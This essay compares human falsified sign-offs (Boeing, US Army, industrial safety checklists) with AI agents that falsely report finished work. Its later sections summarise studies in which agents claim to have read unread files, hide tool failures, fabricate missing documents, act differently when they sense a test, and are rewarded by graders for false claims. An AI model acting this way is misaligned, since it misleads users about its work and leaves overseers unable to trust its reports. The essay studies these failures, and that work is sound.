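In April 2024 Boeing told the FAA that it might not have completed some required inspections on its 787 aircraft. The inspections were meant to confirm adequate electrical bonding and grounding where the wings join the body of the plane. The next month the FAA announced that it was investigating whether Boeing had done the inspections and whether employees had falsified records.

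Scott Stocker, who ran the 787 programme, had already told staff that several people had skipped a required test and recorded it as done. An employee had noticed something irregular and reported it. Boeing said its engineers saw no immediate risk to aircraft in service.

Boeing's management thus accepted the central allegation before the FAA had finished investigating it. An employer's account of its own staff carries less weight than a finding by a regulator or court, but Boeing had little to gain by inventing a story that damaged its reputation. It is less clear how common the practice was, because "several people" could have skipped a handful of tests or done so routinely for months.

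## Why do workers sign for work they did not do?

Boeing's management said several people had skipped a test and recorded it as done. Those two acts can have different causes. A shortage of time may explain why a worker skips a check, but he could still leave the box empty, so something else must explain why he signs.

### More required work than time

Suppose a maintenance crew has 40 checks to do on a machine, each check takes six minutes, and the machine is free for 180 minutes. The crew needs 240 minutes but has time for only 30 checks, so at least ten go undone, however honest the crew is. With *n* checks of *t* minutes each and a window of *T* minutes:

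undone checks ≥ *n* − *T* / *t*

The crew could finish all 40 checks by spending four and a half minutes on each, but they would then be signing for quicker checks than the procedure assumes.

The US Army has had the same problem on a large scale. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 US Army War College study which found that higher headquarters required company commanders to fit 297 days of training into 256 available days. At least 41 days of training, about 14 per cent, could not take place as ordered. In 2012 the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the mandatory training and administrative tasks within the Army's deployment cycle.

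Wong and Gerras asked scores of officers what units did about the excess requirements. Many at first denied ever making a false report, but usually began to hint otherwise after about 20 minutes. A captain recalled that a nine-man squad would have its "smartest dude" take an online course nine times, so that every member had a certificate. Another unit called its platoons to the radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and counted that as its quarterly training on sexual assault. These interviews are good evidence of how false reporting works, but they cannot show how common it is, because Wong and Gerras collected anecdotes and did not count reports.

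Timothy Ludwig, a psychologist who advises companies on safety, found a similar mismatch in oil fields. His *Checklist success* (2014) describes a machine that contributed to most of the losses there, such as injuries and service interruptions. Operators were supposed to maintain it during a 60-minute idle period, using a checklist of more than 100 items, which left less than 36 seconds for each. When Ludwig asked to see completed checklists, they were photocopies on which somebody had crossed out the copied date and written in a new one.

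Ludwig and a group of operators and supervisors cut the list to three items and moved the rest of the work to other times and places. Use of the checks rose by 75 to 300 per cent, depending on the site, and losses linked to one of the targeted behaviours fell by more than 60 per cent. This suggests that the list's length was part of the cause, but Ludwig was evaluating his own intervention and mentions no comparison group.

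A more formal test was less encouraging. For *The Cost of Participation*, a thesis that Ludwig supervised, Boitnott (2012) introduced a checklist of only eight behaviours on several vessels where employees observed how safely their colleagues worked. Neither participation nor the quality of the observations improved, and many employees did not use the new list. The vessels introduced it in quite different ways, so the study is weak evidence against short lists, but it shows that shortening a form may not be enough.

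### When a false signature pays

If the crew leaves ten boxes empty, somebody has to answer for them. Production pressure makes this costly, because the machine may have to stand idle until the work is finished. A worker who weighs only the consequences to himself gains from a false signature when:

*p* × *F* < *A*

Here *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty for a false signature, and *A* is the penalty for admitting the gap, including any reprimand or lost bonus.

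Suppose a worker who admits that a check is unfinished must work two hours of unpaid overtime, while one caught signing falsely is suspended for two weeks and loses 80 hours' pay. The worker then loses less on average by signing falsely if the chance of being caught is below 2/80, or 2.5 per cent. If audits catch 1 per cent of false signatures, the expected penalty is 0.8 hours. Doubling the suspension raises it to only 1.6 hours, which is still less than the overtime. If workers can report unfinished checks without losing time or pay, they have nothing to gain by signing falsely. But if a manager punishes an admission as harshly as a false signature, workers lose less on average by signing falsely whenever there is any chance of not being caught.

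The inequality leaves out conscience, which an experiment on targets shows to be a mistake.

### Targets when nobody seems to be watching

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates sets of seven letters and one minute to make words from each set. Over seven rounds, one group had to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round. A third had the same goal, and its members earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The goal was hard to reach because the researchers had set it at the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study.

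The students then had at least 25 minutes to check their own work with dictionaries. They ticked a box to say whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their unnamed workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed safe. But an extra round used letters unique to each student, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet.

| Group | Students who falsely claimed nine words at least once | False claims in rounds with eight valid words |
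|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal without payment | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal with payment | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Both goal groups made more false claims than the group without a goal. The difference between the two goal groups could be due to chance, so a target seems to encourage false claims even when no money depends on it. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless students would also have underreported their successes, and most errors in the goal groups were overclaims.

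The students tended to lie when they had nearly reached their goal. Some students with goals reported some of their missed rounds honestly and others falsely. They averaged 5 valid words in the rounds they reported honestly and 7.46 in those they reported falsely.

If only *p*, *F* and *A* mattered, every student in the paid group should have claimed $2 for every round, but about 70 per cent of them never made a false claim. Those who did lie were also restrained: only one student took any money beyond what the answer sheet claimed, and it was a single dollar. A better version of the inequality therefore includes *M*, the discomfort a person feels at lying:

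*p* × *F* + *M* < *A*

*M* varies between people, and it is probably smaller for turning eight words into nine than for turning three into nine.

The experiment used a word game, so its results may not apply to aircraft maintenance. The students had also done the task and misreported the result, which is closer to the falsified leak-rate tests at Three Mile Island than to logging a round that nobody made. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* reports that a later experiment with 159 undergraduates also found more cheating under high goals, and that the effect grew when students faced several high goals in a row.

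### Quotas that reward the form

Many industrial companies ask workers to watch each other, mark on a card whether each action was safe, and discuss it with the person they watched. Managers can easily count the cards, but they rarely see the conversations.

*Incentives are the nuclear option* (Ludwig, 2012) answers a reader whose site had rewarded participation with a monthly lunch and raffle. When the site suspended the rewards, participation fell by 45 percentage points. Ludwig pointed out that the site had been rewarding people for handing in cards, whether or not they had observed anyone, and assumed that they had pencil-whipped some of the cards.

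Quotas can have the same effect. EHS Journal's *Safety Observation Programs* describes managers who, disappointed by the response to an observation-card scheme, order everyone to issue five cards a day. A worker with time for two real observations must then invent three or miss the quota. *Earning Voluntary Participation in Behavioral Safety Observations*, by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, reports that quotas usually lower the quality of the data because people fill in the forms without doing the observations.

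The statistical evidence is weaker. A review, *Behavior-based safety 2022*, describes a company that required each of its roughly 200 employees to make one observation a day on a three-page checklist, and saw no improvement in safety. Across the 88 sites the review analyzed, injuries fell most where workers made 16 to 65 observations a month per hundred employees, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that one per person per working day would produce. But the sites were all clients of one consultancy, and nobody measured how many observations were false. In *Does a Quota a Day Keep the (Safety) Doctor Away?*, Young, Bellflowers and colleagues proposed a way to look for false observations. They expected quotas to make the answers less varied, since people who tick "safe" for every item produce nearly identical forms.

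The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general model of this problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In a simple version, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, *e*₁, and one it cannot, *e*₂. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, *b*, for each unit of the measured task. The worker's fatigue, *C*, depends only on total effort, so he chooses *e*₁ and *e*₂ to make this as large as possible:

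*b* × *e*₁ − *C*(*e*₁ + *e*₂)

A worker who moves an hour of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns more and gets no more tired. Any bonus above zero therefore leads workers to put all their effort into the measured task. With safety cards, the measured task is filling them in, and the unmeasured task is watching and talking to colleagues. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both tasks but can measure only one may do best to pay a flat wage, provided that people do some work without a bonus.

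Ludwig knew of a company where that condition seemed to hold. Its workers made more than 150 observations a month without any real incentives. They then worked for a client that rewarded nearly everything. When that job and its rewards ended, observations dropped to about 40 a month. After six months of discussions with crews and honest graphs of the decline, the company got back above 100.

The model explains why workers neglect the unmeasured task, but it does not cover lying. Neglect leads to a false record when a worker can produce the card without making the observation.

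### Unread forms and pointless checks

The operator who crossed out a photocopied date probably did not expect anyone to read the checklist. Every site had piles of completed checklists, and managers had assumed from them that operators were doing the maintenance. When nobody reads a form, a worker who falsifies it has almost no chance of being caught, and may also think the false entry is harmless.

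Officers told Wong and Gerras that junior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan had to make a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account with pictures, after many kinds of incident. One captain, who sometimes had four hours between missions, began saving old storyboards and pasting from them whenever something similar happened. An officer who had made hundreds of storyboards still did not know where any of them went. Staff officers in the Pentagon said they did not trust the compliance data they received.

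Officers took much more care with reports when they understood their purpose. One said that reports of enemy contact or casualties were prompt and accurate because everybody knew what they were for. Since the same people handled both kinds of report, dishonest character alone cannot explain the difference. However, a requirement that seems pointless can also stop people from making reports that matter. Another officer said that some people stopped reporting enemy contact at all because each report meant making a storyboard.

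People sometimes misjudge which checks are pointless. The officers disagreed about whether a soldier's accidental firing of a weapon needed reporting. The mechanics who signed for missing safety caps before the ValuJet crash may also have wrongly thought the check was pointless, because the caps made no difference to the jets they were repairing.

### Superiors who expect the signature

Army rules required supervisors to counsel each officer face to face within the first 30 days of a rating period and every quarter after that. The officer, the supervisor and a more senior officer had to initial a form to confirm the counseling. Wong and Gerras found that the quarterly sessions were extremely rare. Officers still submitted tens of thousands of these forms with false information every year, taking care only that the invented dates did not fall on a weekend.

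A superior who has initialled the same false form cannot easily punish anyone for it, but admitting that the work was not done can get someone into trouble. One major thought the Army would rather have invented dates than an admission that someone had not done the counselling. Another officer pointed out that a commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would be the only one below 100. Each false report of 100 per cent therefore makes it riskier for the next commander to report honestly.

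Fear of blame can also keep workers from reporting honestly in safety programmes. Boitnott notes that if a company rewards a team for having no injuries, a worker who reports one may lose the prize for the whole team. According to Aubrey Daniels International's *Behavioral Observations Gone Wrong*, when companies use observation cards to discipline workers, the workers refuse to fill them in or pencil-whip them.

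Penalties for false signatures therefore raise *F* and should deter them, but penalties for whatever an honest record would reveal raise *A* and make a false record more attractive. A worker who expects to be in trouble either way may not distinguish between the two kinds of penalty.

### How skipped steps become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept departures from a standard. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and continued flying, and each safe return seemed to support that judgement. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. In Vaughan's account, the engineers believed they were working within acceptable limits, and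 were not conspiring or knowingly breaking rules.

The same process can affect routine checks. Suppose a check finds a serious fault once in a thousand times. A worker who skips it 500 times has a 61 per cent chance of never missing a fault, and could reasonably feel that experience shows the check is unnecessary. New staff then learn the shortened job as the normal one. A captain told Wong and Gerras about arriving as a new platoon leader and finding the platoon sergeant printing training certificates in soldiers' names, which the sergeant explained were for mandatory training.

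Signing can become routine in the same way. Wong and Gerras suggest that officers feel a little uneasy the first time they certify something false, but grow numb to it with repetition and eventually treat a signature as a way to get through the bureaucracy. They also think distance makes lying easier, so an officer who would not lie to a superior's face might falsely tick a box on a form. Repetition and distance both reduce *M* in the inequality. These explanations fit what officers described, but the interviews did not test them.

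### False sign-offs that are not knowing lies

The inequality applies only to people who know they are choosing between a false signature and an honest gap, and some false sign-offs involve no such choice.

A worker may sign from habit. Someone who initials the same 20 boxes every day can fill in the whole column without noticing that an interruption made him miss one check. People also confirm that they have read documents they only glanced at, such as the 1,800-word computer-use policy that Wong and Gerras give as an example. Whether that is a lie depends on how much the person thinks "read" requires.

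Workers can end up filing false reports when the deadline falls before the events they have to report. One brigade commander had to submit a report on Friday, so battalions wanted theirs on Thursday and companies had to report on Wednesday, before the events they were describing had happened. The companies did their best, but everyone up to the battalion commander knew the reports were inaccurate.

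Workers can also sign because they trust a colleague's word, like the Navy inspector who apparently believed that an aircraft repair was sound without having looked at it. Two people can then sign when only one of them looked at the work, or when neither did because each assumed the other had.

These cases complicate the comparison with indicator lights, because the inspector was in much the same position as an operator looking at a lamp that shows only that a command was sent. A harsher penalty would do little to deter an inspector who does not realize that a record is false. He needs a clear rule about what his signature means, or a reason to look at the aircraft himself.

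### Dishonest individuals or a faulty system?

People who blame individuals can point out that a shortage of time does not force anyone to lie. The crew in the example could sign for 30 checks and leave ten boxes empty. In the word experiment, most students stayed honest even though they could earn money by cheating and saw almost no risk. Lies told with good intentions can also do serious harm. One captain told Wong and Gerras that he had falsified an officer's distance from an explosion on a report used to assess possible brain injury, because evacuating the officer would have left soldiers without a leader. Another captain asked how someone who lies for the good of his men differs from someone who lies for other reasons.

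People who blame the system reply that honesty changes with the conditions. The researchers assigned the students' goals, and the share who made a false claim was almost three times as high with a paid goal as without one. Wong and Gerras also cite a 1970 Army War College study that found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army". By 2015, almost all of those officers had been replaced, but the problem remained. Ludwig (2018) argues in *Dysfunctional Practices That Kill Your Safety Culture* that blaming a worker leaves the real reasons for an incident in place, so the next person to do the task will take the same risk.

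Those who hold individuals responsible can answer that officers make up the system, and that it changes only if some of them report 85 per cent compliance and face the consequences. Wong and Gerras partly agree. They want leaders at every level to report truthfully, but they also want senior leaders to cut the requirements and accept an honest 85 per cent.

The experiment supports both sides, since more students lied when they had goals, but most students with goals still did not lie. In a particular workplace, the best evidence comes from comparing people with the same workload and supervisors. If one operator in 20 invents entries while the others finish their rounds, the cause is probably that operator, but if nearly everyone does it, replacing a few of them is unlikely to help. An employer has to check the others before deciding, as the Seabrook nuclear plant did in 1992.

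## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Agents are easier to compare on the same job than workers are. A researcher can give one model the same folder of files 20 times and check each final report against the transcript of that run. The results still do not give an overall rate, partly because researchers choose tasks where they expect false reports and partly because they count different things.

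### Five long file reviews

The most detailed count of overclaims comes from OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks by Smyth and colleagues. In each task, an agent gets a folder of files and must write a one-page brief about them.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
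| Decision on whether to release payments software | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Work plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The researchers planted the defects before running any agents. One defect is a nightly backup job that is reported as successful, although no copy has reached the remote store for weeks.

The work was long but feasible. The tools worked, and each of the eight proprietary models could handle any one folder in full at once. The requests put no pressure on the agents and asked them to say how they had scoped their reviews.

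The proprietary models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, ran in their makers' coding programs. Four models with downloadable weights ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews because of its security safeguards. That left 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues checked whether an agent had looked at a file by searching the tool results for lines of text that appear in no other file in the folder. They counted a file as "touched" if the main agent or a helper agent received at least one of these lines. Seeing the file's name in a list did not count. If a run missed any file, another language model compared the agent's final report and written brief with the list of touched files, and classified the run as an admission, an omission or an overclaim.

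### Scoring an invented run

Suppose an agent has to review eight bridge inspection reports. It opens the first five, then searches the other three for the word "crack".

The search finds a line in the sixth report about a crack in the north pier. No other file contains that line, so the sixth report counts as touched. In the seventh it finds "No cracks found", but the second report contains the same words, so this does not count. The eighth report has no match. The agent has touched six files out of eight, and the verdict depends on what it tells the user:

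- "I read five reports and only searched the other three for cracks" is an admission.
- "Two of the eight bridges need repairs", with nothing about unread files, is an omission.
- "I read all eight reports in full" is an overclaim.

If the search had returned a unique line from each of the last three reports, OverclaimBench would have counted the run as touching every file. The agent could then have said it had read all eight reports in full, after seeing only one line of each of those three, and OverclaimBench would not have recorded an overclaim.

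The benchmark therefore misses some false claims. Only 19 per cent of runs read every unique line, and 18 per cent of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off. Some runs certified that they had checked the argument line by line, but restated the faulty step in its correct form.

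The rule for defects is stricter. An agent has "read" a defect only if its tool results included every line needed to identify it. If the sixth bridge report had a wrong load limit on its last page, the agent in the example would have touched the file without reading the defect.

### What the agents reported

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9 per cent. In those incomplete reviews, agents explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8 per cent of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5 per cent of the time, and admitted it 19.6 per cent of the time. Across all runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 36 per cent and did not mention the gap in 19 per cent.

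Some of the gaps were very large. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and told the user that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra's omission was subtler. It correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but compiling a file does not show its text to the model, and the model had not read 85 of the files.

Agents that read less than a tenth of a folder claimed a complete review about as often as agents that read nearly all of it. The students in the word-game experiment, by contrast, tended to lie when they had fallen just short.

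The overclaims are also evidence against the comparison to faulty indicator lights, which predicts few false reports about reading files. OverclaimBench found 409 such reports on tasks where the reading tools worked.

The planted defects show what a user could lose by trusting a report:

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file touched | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
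| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents missed defects at 1.8 times the rate in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they touched every file. The main reason is that they had not read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8 per cent of the time when they had not.

Honest runs missed even more defects, partly because admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But an admission gives the user a reason to look again, while the user of an overclaiming agent would probably stop. In one run, Claude Opus 5 said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs in a particular folder, so its user would know where to continue.

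### Adding helper agents

If agents leave files unread because the job is long, splitting it up should help. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 more runs of six Claude and GPT models. They told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to helper agents (subagents) in half of the runs and prohibited delegation in the other half.

| | Helpers prohibited | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
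| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Overclaims among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Overclaims and omissions among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Helpers made the reviews more thorough, but when a review was still incomplete, the agents admitted it less often. Smyth and colleagues concluded that helpers do not improve honesty.

A user might still prefer the arrangement with helpers, because it produced fewer misleading reports in total. The percentages in the last row correspond to 276 misleading reports out of 600 (46 per cent) without helpers and 183 out of 600 (about 31 per cent) with them. The incomplete reviews in the two groups may also differ in difficulty, since helpers presumably finished the easier ones. Claude Opus 5 left only six reviews incomplete with helpers, so its misleading rate of 83 per cent represents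 five runs.

Opus 5 used no helpers in the main study and left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete. When later instructions prohibited helpers and told it to do all the work itself, it left only 28 incomplete. The tasks were otherwise the same, so this unplanned comparison suggests that the new instructions may have made it considerably more thorough. Its reports were no more honest about the remaining gaps. It admitted to 25 of the 61 incomplete reviews in the main study and 7 of the 28 in the later one.

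### How far the OverclaimBench rates apply

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agent work in general. They used large folders with scattered evidence, partly to resemble real software and partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. Five tasks is also a small sample, however often each model repeats them. The team developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. Length limits could explain some of the failures by the four models with downloadable weights.

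Using a language model as judge seems to be a smaller problem. It judged each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91 per cent of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, so the share of admissions is more reliable than the split between the other two.

Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Opus 5 during its own audits and found signs in 32 per cent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, and criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse. Smyth and colleagues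 tried to make their tasks look like ordinary work, and point out that their rates would be too low if agents overclaim more when they seem to be unobserved.

### Tasks with broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what happens when an agent cannot do what the user asked, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their work. They wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics in which a tool failed, a file lacked the necessary information or a download was impossible. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced.

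The title refers to long-standing research on how subordinates in organizations mislead their superiors. They may hide problems or report only good results, to look competent or avoid punishment. The US Army officers who submitted forms about counselling sessions that never happened would be an example.

The definition that Guo and colleagues use for agents does not require any such motive. It relies on a function, Φ, which equals 1 if a task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Upward deception occurs when:

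Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(transcript, goal)

Both values can only be 0 or 1, so the condition holds only when the final report indicates success and the transcript indicates failure. The comparison with subordinates fits because the user sees only the report, while the transcript records what happened. It does not show that agents make false reports for the same reasons people do.

GPT-5 judged whether each final report disclosed the problem. An agent that guessed or used another source still counted as honest if it told the user.

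| Obstacle | Failures hidden, average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools do not work | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| File lacks the information needed | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| File is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| No tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| File to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

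In the task with a similar file nearby, the figure counts agents that took their answer from the wrong file without saying so. For example, an agent that could not open a presentation marked "final" might use the numbers in a text file beside it.

When some agents could not download a document, they wrote one themselves, saved it under the name the user had requested and reported success. On average, this happened in 22 per cent of the tasks with no download tool and 45 per cent of those where the file did not exist. These figures exclude cases where the agent hinted, in its report or in the file, that the contents were invented. GPT-5 often wrote such files but consistently labelled them as synthetic, so its rates were 5 and 0 per cent.

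Inventing a file is more serious than falsely claiming to have read something. A user who checks the folder will find a document with the right name, and anyone who uses it later may not know that an agent made it up.

Guo and colleagues then changed the requests for three models that had often hidden failures. The table shows the percentage of failures the models hid before and after each change.

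| Change to the request | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fixed answer format | 87.5 → 47.5 | 95.0 → 72.5 | 87.5 → 52.5 |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8 → 25.0 | 83.3 → 50.0 | 77.5 → 30.0 |
| Remove the task that follows the download | 90.0 → 70.0 | 90.0 → 76.3 | 62.5 → 60.0 |

A fixed format might require the agent to choose one of several options and write nothing else. The agent then has no good way to say that the file would not open, much as Canadian nurses with a single tick box had no good way to record half a checklist. Companies often impose fixed formats so that other software can process the answers, and this may suppress reports of failure. But the format was only part of the cause, since all three models still hid about half or more of the failures without it.

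The explicit instruction reduced hidden failures by about 60 per cent for two of the models and 40 per cent for Kimi K2, so those agents were able to report many of the failures they would otherwise have hidden. This result favours the comparison with falsified sign-offs over the one with faulty indicator lights, because an instruction would make no difference to a badly wired lamp. The three models had unusually high rates of hidden failures to begin with, and the effect could be different for others.

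Removing the follow-up task made the models less likely to hide a failed download but not less likely to invent files, and two of them invented files slightly more often. Removing hints about the missing document's contents had little effect on either behavior.

### Complaints in real coding sessions

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents, recorded from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.58 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that an upload or a set of tests had succeeded.

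That percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions or final reports. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18 per cent of the sessions contained one, and fewer if some sessions contained several. However, the method cannot detect false reports that developers never noticed or corrected without complaining.

The category also includes honest mistakes, such as an agent saying that a button works when it doesn't. Inaccurate reports appeared together with faulty code more often than expected by chance, which suggests that some were honest mistakes. In what the developer can check, these mistakes are closer to the false successes in Advani's study. But in 28 per cent of the episodes, the agent also broke an explicit instruction from the developer, often by reporting that it had met a requirement when visible evidence indicated otherwise.

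False reports made up 27 per cent of complaints about command-line agents and 20 per cent of complaints about agents built into a code editor. But developers complained less often overall on the command line. Multiplying each share by the average number of complaints per message gives roughly 1.4 complaints about false reports per hundred developer messages on the command line and 2.7 in an editor. Developers may have had less cause to complain on the command line, or they may have watched the agent less closely.

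The share of complaints that concerned false reports rose over the period, while complaints per message fell. That share can rise even if false reports become rarer. For example, if complaints fall from 10 to 6 per hundred messages and the share about false reports rises from 20 to 25 per cent, complaints about false reports fall from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages. The rise in share was not statistically significant when command-line and editor sessions were analysed separately. All the developers had chosen to make their logs public, and they may not be typical users.

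*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, falls between the laboratory tests and real use. It based 16 coding tasks on interviews with programmers and summaries of real sessions, and had a language model play the user, once neutrally and once rudely. Another model reviewed the resulting 32 sessions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, seven of the 32 reviews (22 per cent) flagged unreliable checking or reporting, including final reports of passing tests after the transcript had recorded failed checks. The similarity to the figure from Tang and colleagues is a coincidence, because theirs is a share of complaints rather than sessions.

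### What AI companies measure

AI companies publish some of their own measurements in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two relevant tests that compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OverclaimBench.

OpenAI counted misleading statements in agents' final reports on coding tasks, including false claims about completed actions, checks and work still running in the background. Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra when both models were at their maximum reasoning effort. In another test, the agent needed a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

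These ratios are evidence that a newer model can make far fewer false reports, although they come from the company that sells it. They do not measure how often either model misleads its users, because OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran the tests without the standing instructions its products use to discourage deception. OverclaimBench did not include Astra, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to long file reviews.

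Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models also include scores for false completion claims, according to Smyth and colleagues. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. The Navy inspector did something similar when he signed off on a repair he had not looked at.

Honesty results in system cards may concern behaviour other than false completion reports. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. The model more often followed a company's standing instructions to assert something false, which is different from falsely telling a user, without any such instruction, that it has finished a job.

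Outside tests also become outdated quickly. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to the Fable model tested in OverclaimBench.

### Where false reports are most common

Agents seem more likely to hide a problem when it produces no error message. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, a broken reading tool produced an error, while a file without the necessary information opened normally, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Ten of the 11 models hid the second problem more often than the first. Skipping a file in a long review is similar, because it produces no error either. But agents also hid most of the failures that did produce an error, so the lack of a warning cannot be the whole explanation.

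Models differ greatly in how often they admit a gap. The following table gives the OverclaimBench results for incomplete reviews in the main study, with percentages rounded:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admission | Omission | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
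| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Which model looks most honest depends on whether failing to mention a gap counts as dishonest. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest overclaims, but two-thirds of its incomplete reviews did not mention the gap. When Claude Opus 5's reviews were incomplete, it always either disclosed the gap or claimed a complete review.

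Models from the same developer often behaved similarly, though the Claude models varied more. The three GPT-5.6 models admitted the gap in 14 of 219 incomplete reviews, or 6 per cent, while the two GLM models did so in 41 of 120, or 34 per cent. Smyth and colleagues also compared models within the Claude and GPT families in the experiment with helpers, and found no effect of capability on how often incomplete reviews were misleading.

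Claude Fable 5 was the most thorough agent, touching every file in 47 of its 100 reviews, but it was not the most accurate about what it had missed. It overstated its coverage in 39 of the other 53 reviews.

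## Do incentives and pressure produce agents' false reports?

The agents in OverclaimBench faced no deadline, bonus or impatient supervisor, yet they falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 36 per cent of runs. If incentives produced those claims, the incentives probably came from the models' training.

### A grader that sees only the final report

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times and graders score its work. Reward hacking is when a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

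Suppose the grader reads only the final report. "I reviewed all twelve contracts" then earns the same score whether the agent opened twelve contracts or three. A better grader checks some of the work and catches some false claims. Let it give 1 point for a claim of completion that it accepts, 0 for a false claim that it catches, and 0.3 for an honest admission that the work is unfinished. If it catches a fraction *q* of false claims, a false claim earns on average:

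(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0 = 1 − *q*

This is more than 0.3 whenever *q* is below 0.7. Training therefore favours false claims over admissions unless the grader catches at least 70 per cent of the false claims.

The threshold depends on the scores. If an admission earns nothing, a false claim scores higher on average unless the grader catches every one. If instead a caught claim loses a point, the average score for a false claim falls to 1 − 2*q* and the threshold drops to 35 per cent. The calculation resembles that of a worker weighing the risk of getting caught against the consequences of admitting a gap. But it leaves out the discomfort that kept most students honest in the word-game experiment, although a model may start this training with some tendency towards honesty.

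Real work also earns 1 point, so a false claim has no advantage when the agent can easily finish the job. Suppose the agent succeeds in half of its attempts and the grader catches half of all false claims:

| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attempts the work and admits any failure | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 |
| Attempts the work and claims success after a failure | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
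| Skips the work and claims success | 0.5 |

This grader discourages the agent from skipping the work but still rewards it for lying about failed attempts.

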